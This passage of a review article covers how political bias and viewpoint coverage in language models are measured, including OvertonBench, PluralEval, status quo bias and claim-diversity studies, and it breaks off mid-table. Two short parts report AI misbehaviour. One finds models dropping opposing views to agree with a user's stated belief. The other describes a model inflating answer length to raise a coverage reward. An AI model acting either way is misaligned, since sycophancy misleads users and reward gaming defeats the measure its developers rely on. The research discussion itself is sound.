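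OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal to neutral to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking graded the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased), checking for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing without a good reason. The scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias. Charged liberal questions led to more biased answers than charged conservative ones did.

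Unequal coverage, which OpenAI lists among the three most common faults, is the closest of the five to single-viewpoint bias. But the wording of a question can make good coverage easier. The neutral question about the US border already includes security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, so an answer that follows the prompt will cover all three. A user who only asked for an essay about the border would not give the model that list.

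OpenAI also estimates that under 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses presumably have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 100 were political, up to 1% of the political ones could show signs of bias under this estimate.

Each company tested its own products, chose its own definition of bias and used one of its own models as the main grader. Both companies have since replaced the models whose scores they published. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) uses human evaluators instead and treats an answer as neutral if approval is balanced. Its 200 prompts come from Reddit posts on 20 issues. Approval is a useful check on a grader's opinion, but readers can approve of an answer without noticing what it leaves out.

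### What US procurement rules require

Since July 2025, the United States federal government has made "ideological neutrality" a condition for buying language models. Under Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), models should be nonpartisan, and developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. The order requires officials to let vendors comply by disclosing information such as a system prompt or test results.

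The White House budget office set out the details in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). New contracts for language models must require compliance with the principles, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Agencies must ask vendors for at least an acceptable use policy, documentation such as a model card, resources for users, and a way for users to report outputs that break the rules. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. The rules exempt national security systems and expire after two years unless the budget office extends them.

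A vendor could therefore submit Paired Prompts results as evidence, but no score would settle whether a model complies, because the memo sets no pass mark. The ban on built-in judgments also depends on what developers intended, which a stance test can't detect. If a model leans left only because its web text did, no one intended the lean. Even a deliberate lean could be acceptable if the developer disclosed it to users. A test of outputs is more relevant to the general demand for nonpartisan tools, but the order doesn't define "nonpartisan" in a way that anyone could score.

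Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Later documents apply the policy without choosing a test. The Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance on applying the memo to its own purchases. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* explains that the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, proposed a revised clause requiring contractors to ensure that a model is "developed and monitored" according to the principles. The monitoring requirement could make tests of outputs more important, since it covers what a model does after development.

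### Existing policies and new ones

A model's stance can also depend on which policy is already in force. Wynes, Shah and Milardović showed this in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (*Environmental Research Communications*, 2026). ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes one of their dilemmas. A political staffer asks whether to pause wind turbines while birds migrate, which would cut the turbines' emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises against the pause. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

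The researchers wrote 24 scenarios of this kind and varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%. They presented each version as both a new plan and an existing one, for a total of 4,800 prompts per chatbot across six chatbots. A judge model classified the advice. According to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), the chatbots recommended going ahead 70% of the time when the plan was already in place and 34% when it was new. Only 6.2% of the variation in answers came from differences between the chatbots, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

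ScholarPeer also reports the effect as an odds ratio of 7.5. The two averages alone imply a ratio of about 4.5 (0.70/0.30 divided by 0.34/0.66), so the higher figure probably comes from an analysis that compares similar cases, such as trade-offs of the same size. The study found no clear status quo bias in advice on recipes or home heating.

Some caution about repeal is reasonable, because changing a policy has costs and someone presumably found the existing one convincing. People also tend to favor what already exists. In *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), participants rated a town layout lower when they read that it was planned than when they read that it already existed.

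A preference for the word "no" could also produce part of the effect. In the wind turbine example, a chatbot that always said no would reject the pause and then reject its repeal. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which models leaned towards "no" and towards inaction in moral dilemmas.

In stance tests, this effect can make the same model seem to hold opposite opinions. Suppose a model has no view on the voting age but supports existing policies 70% of the time and new ones 34% of the time. In a country where the voting age is 18, a test asks whether to lower it to 16, and the model favours 16 in 34% of its answers. In Austria, where the voting age is already 16, the test asks whether to keep it, and the model favours 16 in 70% of its answers. A researcher would conclude that the model opposes votes at 16 in the first country and supports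 them in Austria. Asking both versions of the question in both countries would give average support of 52% and show the model's 36-point preference for existing policies separately.

The same problem can produce a false political lean. A model that prefers existing policy will look conservative if most of the questions in a test propose left-wing reforms, and progressive if most ask about repealing such reforms. Paired prompts don't automatically solve this, because often one prompt in a pair supports current law and the other supports changing it.

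Writing requests may be less vulnerable than requests for advice to a bias against change. Many of IssueBench's neutral framings, such as "AI regulation", don't specify whether a policy exists. Many of the Swedish proposals would change policy, for example by introducing an aviation tax, yet no model mostly opposed any of them. This is probably because an essay request can include the thesis to argue, as the one about adopting the euro did, whereas someone who asks whether to adopt a proposal wants a decision. If so, the same model could write an essay supporting a proposal and also recommend rejecting it, and neither result would be the model's "real" stance.

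### Neutral texts can still be narrow

Even a perfect stance test would miss much of single-viewpoint bias, because a stance label describes a text's balance but not how much the text contains. Suppose people offer five reasons for a policy and five against it, and four models each write 100 texts about the policy.

| Model | What each text contains | Labels | Reasons used in all 100 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
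| The avoider | Background facts and no reasons | 100 neutral | 0 of 10 |
| The repeater | The same reason for and the same reason against | 100 neutral | 2 of 10 |
| The rotator | One reason for and one against, which vary between texts | 100 neutral | 10 of 10 |
| The debater | One reason for one side, which varies between texts | 50 pro, 50 con | 10 of 10 |

IssueBench would give the avoider, the repeater and the rotator identical results. Its middle label covers both texts that take no position and texts that weigh several, so it can't tell them apart. The debater would look less neutral than the avoider, even though the debater's texts contain every reason and the avoider's contain none. None of the four leans to one side overall.

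The repeater matters most in practice because its fault is hard to see. Each of its essays looks fair, and a reader who compared two would find both equally fair. But if 10,000 people asked it for help with a letter, they would all get the same two reasons. A judge model that labels one text at a time cannot detect this repetition.

Defenders of stance tests can reply that direction is what matters in an election, where a consistent push towards one side could change votes. That is a good reason to measure stance but a weaker reason to treat neutrality as the goal, since a developer could raise a model's neutrality score by training it to say less. A model could also become neutral by adding arguments it used to omit, so tests of coverage are needed to show whether neutral answers contain more viewpoints in practice. Unlike a stance scale, those tests need a list of the viewpoints that an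 answer could have included.

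## Measuring how many viewpoints one answer covers

A coverage test compares an answer with a list of the viewpoints that people hold on a question. Two fractions summarise the comparison:

- Coverage is the share of the listed viewpoints that appear in the answer.
- Validity is the share of the answer's viewpoints that appear on the list.

Coverage alone is easy to inflate because it doesn't penalize an answer for including positions that nobody holds. In the town from earlier, residents hold three positions on the voting age: A (keep it at 18), B (lower it for local elections) and C (lower it for all elections). One answer presents A and B. Another presents all three, plus four proposals that no resident supports, such as voting at 12 and voting at 25.

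| Answer | Coverage | Validity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 0.80 |
| A, B, C and four invented proposals | 3/3 = 1.00 | 3/7 = 0.43 | 0.60 |

The longer answer gets full coverage because it lists enough possibilities to include C. F1, which combines the two fractions as 2 × coverage × validity / (coverage + validity), is higher for the shorter answer.

An invented view can also raise coverage directly if the judge is lenient. Suppose an answer gives A and then suggests letting 16-year-olds vote if they pass a civics exam. No resident holds the second view, but a judge might match it to B because both give 16-year-olds a limited vote. Coverage would then rise from 1/3 to 2/3 even though the answer doesn't include B.

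Few researchers have measured coverage against real people's views. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed work available by October 2026 and found four eligible studies of Overton pluralism. None of the four broke its results down by country or social group.

### OvertonBench

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, let people decide for themselves whether an answer represented them. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, works like this:

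1. A sample of 1,208 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party, each received three of 60 questions. Fifteen questions were political. The other 45 covered subjects such as religion, family and work.
2. For each question, participants wrote a short opinion of their own. They then rated answers from eight models on how well each represented their perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully).
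3. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other participants.
4. Software grouped the people who had voted alike. Each group counts as one viewpoint.
5. An answer covers a viewpoint if the group's mean rating of it is at least 4.

The models, which include GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, date from late 2024 and early 2025. About 60 people answered each question.

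The grouping method comes from Polis, an online tool that maps opinion in large discussions. The method sets the number of groups separately for each question, and it found 3 groups on trans rights and 19 on firing government workers. Members approved of 85% of the statements they voted on from their own group and 49% of those from other groups. The grouping itself creates some of that gap, because the software used the same votes to form the groups.

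In principle, Poole-Dayan and colleagues count a viewpoint as covered if most of the people who hold it feel represented, but their cut-off for the average rating can be stricter than that. For example, ratings of 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1 average only 2.8, so the viewpoint wouldn't count as covered, even though three of the five people felt mostly represented.

One question asked whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights. The software found six viewpoints, and OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them. About 61% of participants wanted stricter laws to reduce violence, and about 5% accepted regulation but affirmed gun rights. The calculation is:

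coverage = 2/6 ≈ 0.33

weighted coverage ≈ 0.61 + 0.05 = 0.66

The weighted version counts each viewpoint by the share of participants who hold it. The other seven models scored 0 on this question, but their answers may still have included the case for stricter laws. A supporter of stricter laws might give a 3 to an answer that presents both sides, and a group of supporters who did so would count as uncovered.

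After adjustment for difficulty, coverage over all 60 questions ranged from 0.35 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.417 for DeepSeek V3 (the abstract gives the range as 0.35 to 0.41). Only Gemma's score differed significantly from the average.

| Answers | Coverage | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Covering only the largest viewpoint | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
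| All eight models' answers pooled | 0.69 | 0.77 |

Seven of the eight models did worse on the weighted measure than an answer that satisfied only the largest group would. Even with all the models' answers pooled, almost a third of the viewpoints were missing.

Some of these viewpoints have only one holder, but unweighted coverage counts every viewpoint equally. On a question about Russia as an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick each covered four of eight viewpoints, so both scored 0.5. When viewpoints were weighted by how many participants held them, Claude scored 0.07 and Llama scored 0.86. These scores are consistent with a group of 59 participants in which the four viewpoints Claude covered had one holder each and the four Llama covered had 51 in total.

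The ranking also depends on the questions. On the political questions, o4-mini came first and DeepSeek V3 last, but DeepSeek V3 came first on the other 45, where o4-mini was significantly below average. In an earlier version of the study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, with 100 participants and 30 questions, o4-mini ranked first overall.

### A judge model in place of the raters

Recruiting a thousand people for every new model is expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro as a substitute for human raters on the political questions. Gemini received a participant's written opinion and ratings of seven answers, then predicted the participant's rating of the eighth. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the real ratings. Averaging the participant's other seven ratings gave a correlation of 0.64.

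The main result is a rank correlation of 0.88 between the judge's scores for whole models and the human scores. This overstates how well the judge would rank a set of new models. Poole-Dayan and colleagues replaced one model's human ratings at a time with the judge's and kept the human ratings for the other seven, so most of each ranking already matched the human one. Ranking all eight models by the judge's scores gives a correlation of about 0.26 with the human ranking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet accounts for much of the difference, because people ranked it seventh and the judge ranked it first. Without Claude, the correlation is about 0.68.

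The human scores are close together, and small errors can change their order, so the judge's scores for later models are rough estimates. The judge gave Grok 4 a score of 0.35, GPT-5.1 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.19, which was the lowest of the eleven models it scored.

### Coverage and neutrality

Seven of the models and all 15 political questions were also in an earlier study where people compared pairs of answers for political slant. Models with higher coverage tended to be rated less neutral (a correlation of −0.41). o4-mini, which had the highest coverage on these questions, was rated the second most slanted in the earlier study.

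Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that a bland, centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out minority views. It's also possible that o4-mini took sides more clearly and so satisfied the groups that agreed with it. The evidence for any relation is weak, since there are only seven models and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.89 to 0.50.

### When the user's opinion is known

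OvertonBench's questions don't mention what the user thinks, but people often share their opinions when they talk to a chatbot. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to coverage when they do.

The reference viewpoints come from WildSCOPE, a dataset of about 1,200 Reddit threads from a politics forum, an economics forum and a forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a personal dispute. The evaluation method, PluralEval, splits each comment into single claims, called atomic opinions. For example, a comment on the voting age that said "Keep it at 18, because most 16-year-olds live at home and few follow politics" would become a position and two separate reasons. Software groups claims that make the same point, and a summary of each group serves as one reference viewpoint. A judge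 model then decides whether a model's answer expresses each summary, and these decisions are used to calculate coverage, validity and F1. Because reasons count separately, an answer can't get full coverage by giving one stock argument for each position.

The models covered fewer viewpoints when the prompt revealed the user's belief, and they mainly dropped views that opposed it. This is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. Someone who says that the voting age should stay at 18 would therefore tend to get fewer arguments for lowering it than someone who only asks whether it should be lowered. Tests that leave out the user's belief probably overstate the coverage that users get when they reveal theirs.

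A stated belief also made the models worse at judging which views were popular. In one test on the personal-dispute forum, GPT-4.1 picked the more upvoted of two opinions 77.4% of the time when no belief was stated and 71.2% of the time when one was.

One peer reviewer pointed out that the paper's sycophancy test pools coverage over several answers to the same prompt, which can overstate the coverage for a user who sees only one. Another asked for evidence that people perceive higher-scoring answers as more pluralistic. Mundada and colleagues replied that raters would first have to know every viewpoint in the thread, which is hard to arrange. They also agreed to interpret the results as specific to Reddit.

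Their check of the judge is more worrying. The judge agreed with human raters on 80 of 100 answer–viewpoint pairs, and most of its errors were lenient, accepting subtly different opinions on the same topic. If it accepted 50 of the pairs and nearly all its errors were of this kind, close to 20 of those 50 matches were wrong. A measured coverage of 50% could really be about 30%. Mundada and colleagues argue that comparisons between models still hold because the judge is lenient with all of them. That assumes it is equally lenient with each, but a model that writes in generalities probably benefits more than one that makes specific claims.

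### Feeling represented or being included

In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models to present many perspectives and tested them on OvertonBench's questions. They changed the judge model's prompt because the original often biases the judge towards answers that take one side. Under the original prompt, the judge assesses how well the whole answer represents a particular participant. Under theirs, it decides whether the answer contains at least one clear perspective that matches the participant's opinion, with instructions not to penalise an answer just for including other perspectives.

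The town example shows how much this can matter. Suppose each resident gives a 5 to an answer that argues only for their position, a 3 to a fair overview that gives their position a third of the space, and a 1 to an answer that leaves that position out.

| Answer | Coverage by felt representation | Coverage by inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Overview of A, B and C | 0/3 | 3/3 |
| Case for A alone | 1/3 | 1/3 |

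The one-sided answer scores higher than the overview if coverage means that people feel represented, but lower if it means that the answer includes their views. These ratings are invented, but similar real ratings would explain why seven models scored 0 on gun control.

Inclusion is closer to what Overton pluralism means, since it requires an answer to contain the reasonable views, not to make each reader feel represented. But an answer could get credit for including C with one grudging sentence that C's supporters would recognise as a caricature. Fu and colleagues' prompt partly guards against this by requiring the matching perspective to be prominent. Still, people who hold a view can tell better than a judge model whether an answer presents it fairly. Researchers could ask participants whether the answer includes their view and whether it states that view fairly, without asking whether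 they feel the whole answer represents them.

Under the altered prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 0.44 when told to cover multiple perspectives. Qwen3 8B, a much smaller model, scored 0.34 with the same instruction. After Fu and colleagues trained it, it scored 0.43 without the instruction. These scores are not directly comparable with the original ones, although they look similar, because the judge was a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Fu and colleagues report no scores for the same answers under the original prompt.

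### Can models count and match viewpoints?

A judge model can measure coverage only if it can tell viewpoints apart. Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSPECTRA*, tested this ability with 762 arguments on 100 topics from Kialo, a debating website where users post short arguments for and against a claim. They had GPT-4o rewrite each argument five times in the style of related Reddit comments, which increased the average length from 14 words to about 98.

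The benchmark has three tasks. In the counting task, a model gets a passage that mixes sentences from several opinions and counts the distinct opinions in it. In the matching task, it pairs the rewritten arguments with the originals. In the polarity task, it classifies a mixed passage by the side it supports overall.

Models tended to count too many viewpoints. They also misread concessions, in which a writer grants the other side a point before rejecting its conclusion. Both errors could distort a coverage score. If a model that builds the reference list splits B into two viewpoints, an answer that presents A and C scores 2/4 instead of 2/3. If a judge reads "16-year-olds do pay tax, but the voting age should stay at 18" as an argument for C, a one-sided answer gets credit for covering both sides.

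Some of the overcounting may not be an error. A rewrite seven times as long as the original can add new considerations, and a model that counts one of them as a separate viewpoint could be right. Nie and colleagues checked 100 rewrites by hand and scored them 4.92 out of 5 for fidelity to the original opinion, but a faithful rewrite can still contain extra arguments. Counting opinions in a shuffled passage is also harder than the judge's job in PluralEval, which is to check an answer against a written list. PERSPECTRA is therefore better evidence against letting a model list the viewpoints unaided than against letting it check an answer against a list that people have approved.

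### Is full coverage a sensible target?

Poole-Dayan and colleagues treat 1.0 as the theoretical maximum and any gap below it as room for improvement. Part of that gap may be impossible to close, because groups with opposing views would all have to rate the same answer 4 or higher on average. Even the pooled answers, which could please each group separately, reached only 0.69. The participants never rated an overview by a skilled human writer, so it's unclear whether 0.4 is a poor score or close to the best one answer can achieve.

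Length is a practical limit. An answer that gave each of the 19 viewpoints on firing government workers just 40 words would run to 760 words, and many users would stop reading before the end. More viewpoints are also harder to cover. In Fu and colleagues' main test, GPT-5.4's average match with the reference fell from 44.8 to 34.6 out of 100 as the number of reference perspectives rose from five to ten. (A language model wrote most of those perspectives, and people reviewed them, so this test is further from public opinion than OvertonBench.)

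Rewarding coverage can make answers longer without making them better. When Fu and colleagues trained a model with no reward for keeping its perspectives distinct, its answers kept growing, which they describe as inflating length to raise coverage. Adding the reward kept length stable, and the match with the reference was slightly higher. The trained model's final summaries averaged 327 tokens and matched more of the reference than the answers of a larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, which averaged 897 tokens. But the 327 tokens don't include the list of perspectives that the trained model writes before its summary.

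Fringe views raise a problem of principle, because a target of 1.0 gives a view with one supporter in 59 the same claim to space as the majority's. Weighting views by support fixes this, but leaving out a 10% minority would then lower the score by only 0.1. Setting a minimum level of support, as Sorensen and colleagues suggest, is a better compromise because it excludes fringe views and counts all the others equally. With a minimum of 5% on the question about Russia, Claude's coverage would fall from 0.5 to 0, while Llama would still get credit for the largest view. The choice of minimum is a judgment call, and with 60 participants per question, one or two people can decide whether a view meets it.

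Some widely held views rest on factual errors. An answer about vaccines shouldn't present a debunked claim as one option among several just because 10% of people believe it. The answer could mention that people hold the view and explain why it's wrong. This would probably earn no credit under OvertonBench's rule, because the people who hold the view wouldn't feel represented, so a developer who maximised the score would be training the model to treat such claims more gently.

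## Counting distinct claims and perspectives across many answers

Researchers can also measure variety without a list of viewpoints by collecting many answers from a model and counting the distinct claims and perspectives in them. This would reveal a model whose essays each look balanced but always give the same two reasons.

Wright, Masud and colleagues used this approach in *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2025) to test for the knowledge collapse that Peterson had predicted. The 2026 version of their study covers 27 models released between November 2022 and August 2025. Three are from OpenAI, and the rest are from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The 155 topics include nuclear weapons, marriage, the Falklands War and K-pop.

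### From answers to groups of claims

The procedure has four steps:

1. Generate. Each model wrote texts on every topic in response to 200 of IssueBench's writing requests, chosen to ask for information and not fiction. It did this once from memory and once with passages from the web, for a total of 1.7 million texts.
2. Split. Llama 3.1 70B broke the texts into single claims, three sentences at a time. This gave 69.5 million claims, or about 41 per text.
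3. Group. Software put two claims in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that neither could be true without the other.
4. Measure how diverse the groups are.

Two claims go in the same group only if each entails the other. "Austria lowered its voting age in 2007" implies "Austria has lowered its voting age", but not the reverse, so they go in separate groups. Wright and colleagues chose entailment over embedding similarity because a claim and its negation have nearly identical embeddings.

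An average topic had about 450,000 claims, or roughly 100 billion pairs, so the software compared each claim only with the six most similar earlier ones. In a trial that checked the ten most similar, 98.4% of the matches were among the first six.

A judge model rated the claims' faithfulness to the original text at 4.69 out of 5 and the groups' cohesion at 4.08. It also estimated that 13.8% of the ungrouped claims belonged in an existing group. Leaving such claims ungrouped makes a set of answers look more diverse than it is.

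### The effective number

A plain count of groups would give a claim that appears once the same weight as a claim that appears in every text. Wright and colleagues instead use Hill–Shannon diversity, which ecologists use to measure the diversity of species. It starts from the Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of claims that fall in group i. If there are k equally common groups, every share is 1/k and H = ln k. Taking the exponential then gives back k. For unequal shares,

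D = e^H

is the number of equally common groups that would have the same entropy, or the effective number.

The town's positions on the voting age split 70/20/10, so H = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 0.802 and D = 2.23. The three positions are therefore only as diverse as about 2.2 equally common ones. If training sharpens the split to 91/7/2, D drops to about 1.4, although all three positions are still present.

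Roswell, in *How to address sampling issues in biodiversity measurement?*, explains the effective number as an average rarity. A group's rarity is 1 divided by its share, so the three positions have rarities of 1.43, 5 and 10. Different kinds of average, each weighted by the shares, give different members of the Hill family:

| Split | Ordinary average (plain count) | Geometric average (Hill–Shannon) | Harmonic average |
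|---|---|---|---|
| 70/20/10 | 3 | 2.23 | 1.85 |
| 91/7/2 | 3 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| 100/0/0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The plain count does not detect the narrowing in the second row. The harmonic average is 1 divided by the match rate (the chance that two answers agree), and it depends mostly on the largest group. Hill–Shannon diversity lies between these two measures.

The effective number, D, is also easier to interpret than the entropy, H. If each of the town's positions split into two equally common versions, D would double from 2.23 to 4.46, while H would rise only from 0.80 to 1.50.

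### Why equal samples can mislead

A repetitive model may run out of new claims within 200 texts, while a varied one is still producing them at the end. Comparing the two on the same number of answers therefore understates the difference between them.

Ecologists have the same problem when they count insect species. *Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation* (Chao and Jost, 2012) compares a sample of 976 beetles of 140 species from a regrown forest with one of 237 beetles of 112 species from an old forest. The regrown forest looks richer in species, but its sample is about four times as large.

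Their solution is to estimate how complete each sample is. Ecologists call this sample coverage, but it differs from the coverage of a viewpoint list, so "completeness" is clearer. It is the chance that the next beetle belongs to a species already in the sample:

completeness = 1 − (f₁/n) · (n − 1)f₁ / [(n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂]

Here n is the number of beetles, f₁ the number of species caught exactly once and f₂ the number caught exactly twice. If many species turned up only once, many more are probably missing from the sample. The regrown forest had 70 species caught once and 17 caught twice, which gives a completeness of 93%. The old forest had 84 and 10, which gives 65%.

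Rarefaction means discarding beetles at random from the more complete sample until the two samples are comparable. The result depends on what one equalises:

| Basis of comparison | Species in regrown forest | Species in old forest |
|---|---|---|
| All beetles caught | 140 | 112 |
| 237 beetles from each forest | about 70 | 112 |
| 65% completeness in each forest | about 31 | 112 |

Comparing equal numbers of beetles reverses the ranking but still understates the relative gap by more than half. Roswell, Dushoff and Winfree (2021) therefore recommend comparing equally complete samples.

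In studies of language models, researchers count claims instead of beetles. After 200 texts, completeness varied from about 20% to 80% between models, so Wright and colleagues discarded claims until every model matched the least complete one on each topic. They also collected claims from the top Google results, but these were usually under 20% complete. Discarding claims could not bring them up to the models' level, so the researchers treat the search score as a lower limit.

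That is correct if the software groups claims equally well in both kinds of text, but it may not. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* (Chiu and Chao) describes how DNA sequencing errors create false species that appear only once, which inflates estimates of diversity. Failing to match claims that mean the same thing inflates the estimate in the same way. Such failures are probably more common in search results, where many authors word the same fact differently, than in texts from one model that tends to reuse phrases.

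### Models compared with web search

The models' texts were generally less diverse than the search results. The researchers estimated an average effective number of about 2,370 claims for the search results and 1,050 for models working from memory. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), a press release about the study, puts the gap at no less than 18.7% even for GPT-5, the most diverse model.

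Diversity rose over time in the OpenAI, Gemma and Llama families, though not in the largest Llama models, and stayed roughly flat in Qwen. GPT-5's diversity score was more than five times GPT-4o's. Some of that gain could come from longer texts, because longer essays go beyond the basic facts that every essay starts with. The study includes no model newer than GPT-5, so it can't show whether current models are more diverse than the search results.

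Giving models passages from the search results raised their average score by about 70%, to roughly 1,790. The researchers shuffled the relevant passages so that different prompts would get different ones. A commercial chatbot that retrieves the same top passages for everyone would probably gain less.

Larger models were less diverse. Models with up to 8 billion parameters averaged about 1,640, medium-sized ones 1,370, and those with 27 billion or more 1,220. Wright and colleagues suggest using smaller models where diversity matters, but their measure counts false claims as well as true ones. A small model that gives five different wrong dates for a battle adds five groups, while a large model that always gives the right date adds only one. The result is weak grounds for choosing a small model until someone repeats the comparison with only true claims.

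### Country topics and local knowledge

Of the 155 topics, 125 concern people and events from 12 countries. Without retrieval, diversity was similar for most of the countries. Retrieval increased diversity much more for some countries than for others, and most for the United States. The gains were larger where the search results were more diverse (a correlation of 0.73 across the 12 countries and the general topics). All the searches ran from the United States, which may have reduced the variety of pages about other countries.

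The researchers also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. They calculated the effective number of claims that matched articles in each language. This number was higher for English in five of eight countries. In the other three, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The design favours English in two ways. The models wrote in English, so the result doesn't show what they would write in Korean or Portuguese. Wright and colleagues also required each topic's English article, but not the local one, to meet a minimum quality rating, and a fuller English article contains more claims to match. English-speaking users of these models do face the gap, but part of it may come from the articles rather than the models.

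### Is web search a fair baseline?

The search baseline consisted of 20 pages per topic according to the study's main text and 40 according to an appendix. These pages had many authors, whereas each model is a single system. This is the right comparison for studying the effect on public knowledge, because a popular model answers millions of people who would otherwise have read many different authors. It may still seem unfair, since one person who wrote 200 texts about the Berlin Wall would also repeat themselves.

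The difference in the kinds of text is a bigger problem. The web pages averaged 12,836 tokens, while the models could write at most 2,100, the length of a typical page. A long reference article includes details that don't belong in a short essay. The models were also writing essays, posts and letters on request, and few web pages about these topics have the same purpose. The study also included 27 models but only one search engine. In its regression, the margin of error on search's advantage over models without retrieval was nearly as large as the advantage itself.

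*From Searchable to Non-Searchable* (Counts, 2026) provides a second comparison, based on more than 200,000 real exchanges with ChatGPT. For questions a search engine could plausibly have answered, the AI answers were less diverse than Google's results on most topics. However, almost 80% of the questions were not of this kind, and for those, people aren't using a chatbot in place of a search.

A closer comparison would use equal numbers of human and machine texts written for the same task. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) compares models with a separate human sample of the same size, but it uses embeddings and creative tasks.

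The way people ask also affects how much variety they see. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) distinguishes the range a model shows by default from the range it can produce when asked for more. The researchers asked ten models to write about a well-known member of a profession, such as a chemist. Ten repeats of one prompt produced an average of only 1.9 to 4 different valid names, depending on the model. Every model gave more when the user requested several answers at once or kept asking for alternatives. Pooling the answers to 200 different prompts, as Wright and colleagues did, can therefore reveal variety that no single user would see.

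### More claims or more viewpoints?

Most factual claims don't express a viewpoint. The tenth most common group of claims about the Berlin Wall may be more background that people on all sides accept. A model can therefore improve its score by adding facts that express no new viewpoint.

Suppose one model writes 100 essays that all defend the current voting age, drawing equally on 40 claims. Another divides its essays equally among the town's three positions, with a separate set of five claims for each. The first model has an effective number of 40 and the second 15, even though the first never mentions that anyone disagrees. Grouping claims by entailment does separate "the voting age should be 16" from "the voting age should be 18", but these are only two groups among what may be thousands.

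A low score is more informative than a high one. A model that repeats a few claims can't be giving many different reasons, but a high score could come from facts, errors or real disagreement.

In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) count each essay's main argument and supporting reasons, which are closer to viewpoints. They took 195 debates from *The New York Times*, with 1,039 essays by invited writers, and gave the same questions to GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Minimax. They used a judge model to identify which arguments substantially overlapped. At equal sample sizes, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'.

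In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models generated the argument that people should keep basic hygiene but stop pursuing sterility. Two of the nine human writers made that argument. Others wrote about religious purification or how definitions of hygiene vary between cultures.

Two features of the test widen the gap. Kim and colleagues picked one representative argument per model from its repeated answers, so the 3.4% mainly shows that different companies' models favour the same typical argument. It is weak evidence of how much a single model's answers vary. The newspaper's editors also presumably invited writers who would disagree, so the human essays vary more than a random sample would.

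The models' supporting reasons were repetitive too. Among essays that shared a main argument, 41.0% of the human writers' reasons were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'.

When Kim and colleagues asked for a diverse set of essays, 82% of Gemini's main arguments were unique, a higher share than for the human writers. Yet Gemini covered only 55% of the distinct human arguments, and the other models covered about the same share or slightly less. Many of the new arguments matched none of the human ones. They aren't necessarily bad, but a measure that only counts differences would rate Gemini as more pluralistic than the human writers, even though it missed many of their arguments.

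### Book reviews with every topic and one opinion

Majer and colleagues measured variety at two levels, aspects and perspectives, using Goodreads reviews of 100 books. For each book, they split 1,000 human reviews into sentences and grouped sentences with similar embeddings. Each group is an aspect, such as the ending or the main character. They then sorted the reviews into five perspectives, each containing reviews with a similar mix of aspects.

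Each model wrote 100 reviews of each book under three conditions: a plain prompt at temperature 0.7, the same prompt at temperature 1.5, and prompts that gave the model a different persona for each review. An aspect or perspective counts as covered if it appears in at least one review. The table gives the average percentage covered.

| Model | Aspects: plain | Aspects: T = 1.5 | Aspects: personas | Perspectives: plain | Perspectives: T = 1.5 | Perspectives: personas |
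|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41 | 52 | 66 | 36 | 41 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 72 | 77 | 98 | 29 | 29 | 34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 76 | 92 | 32 | 36 | 38 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 73 | 84 | 76 | 43 | 52 | 40 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59 | 74 | 69 | 38 | 45 | 44 |

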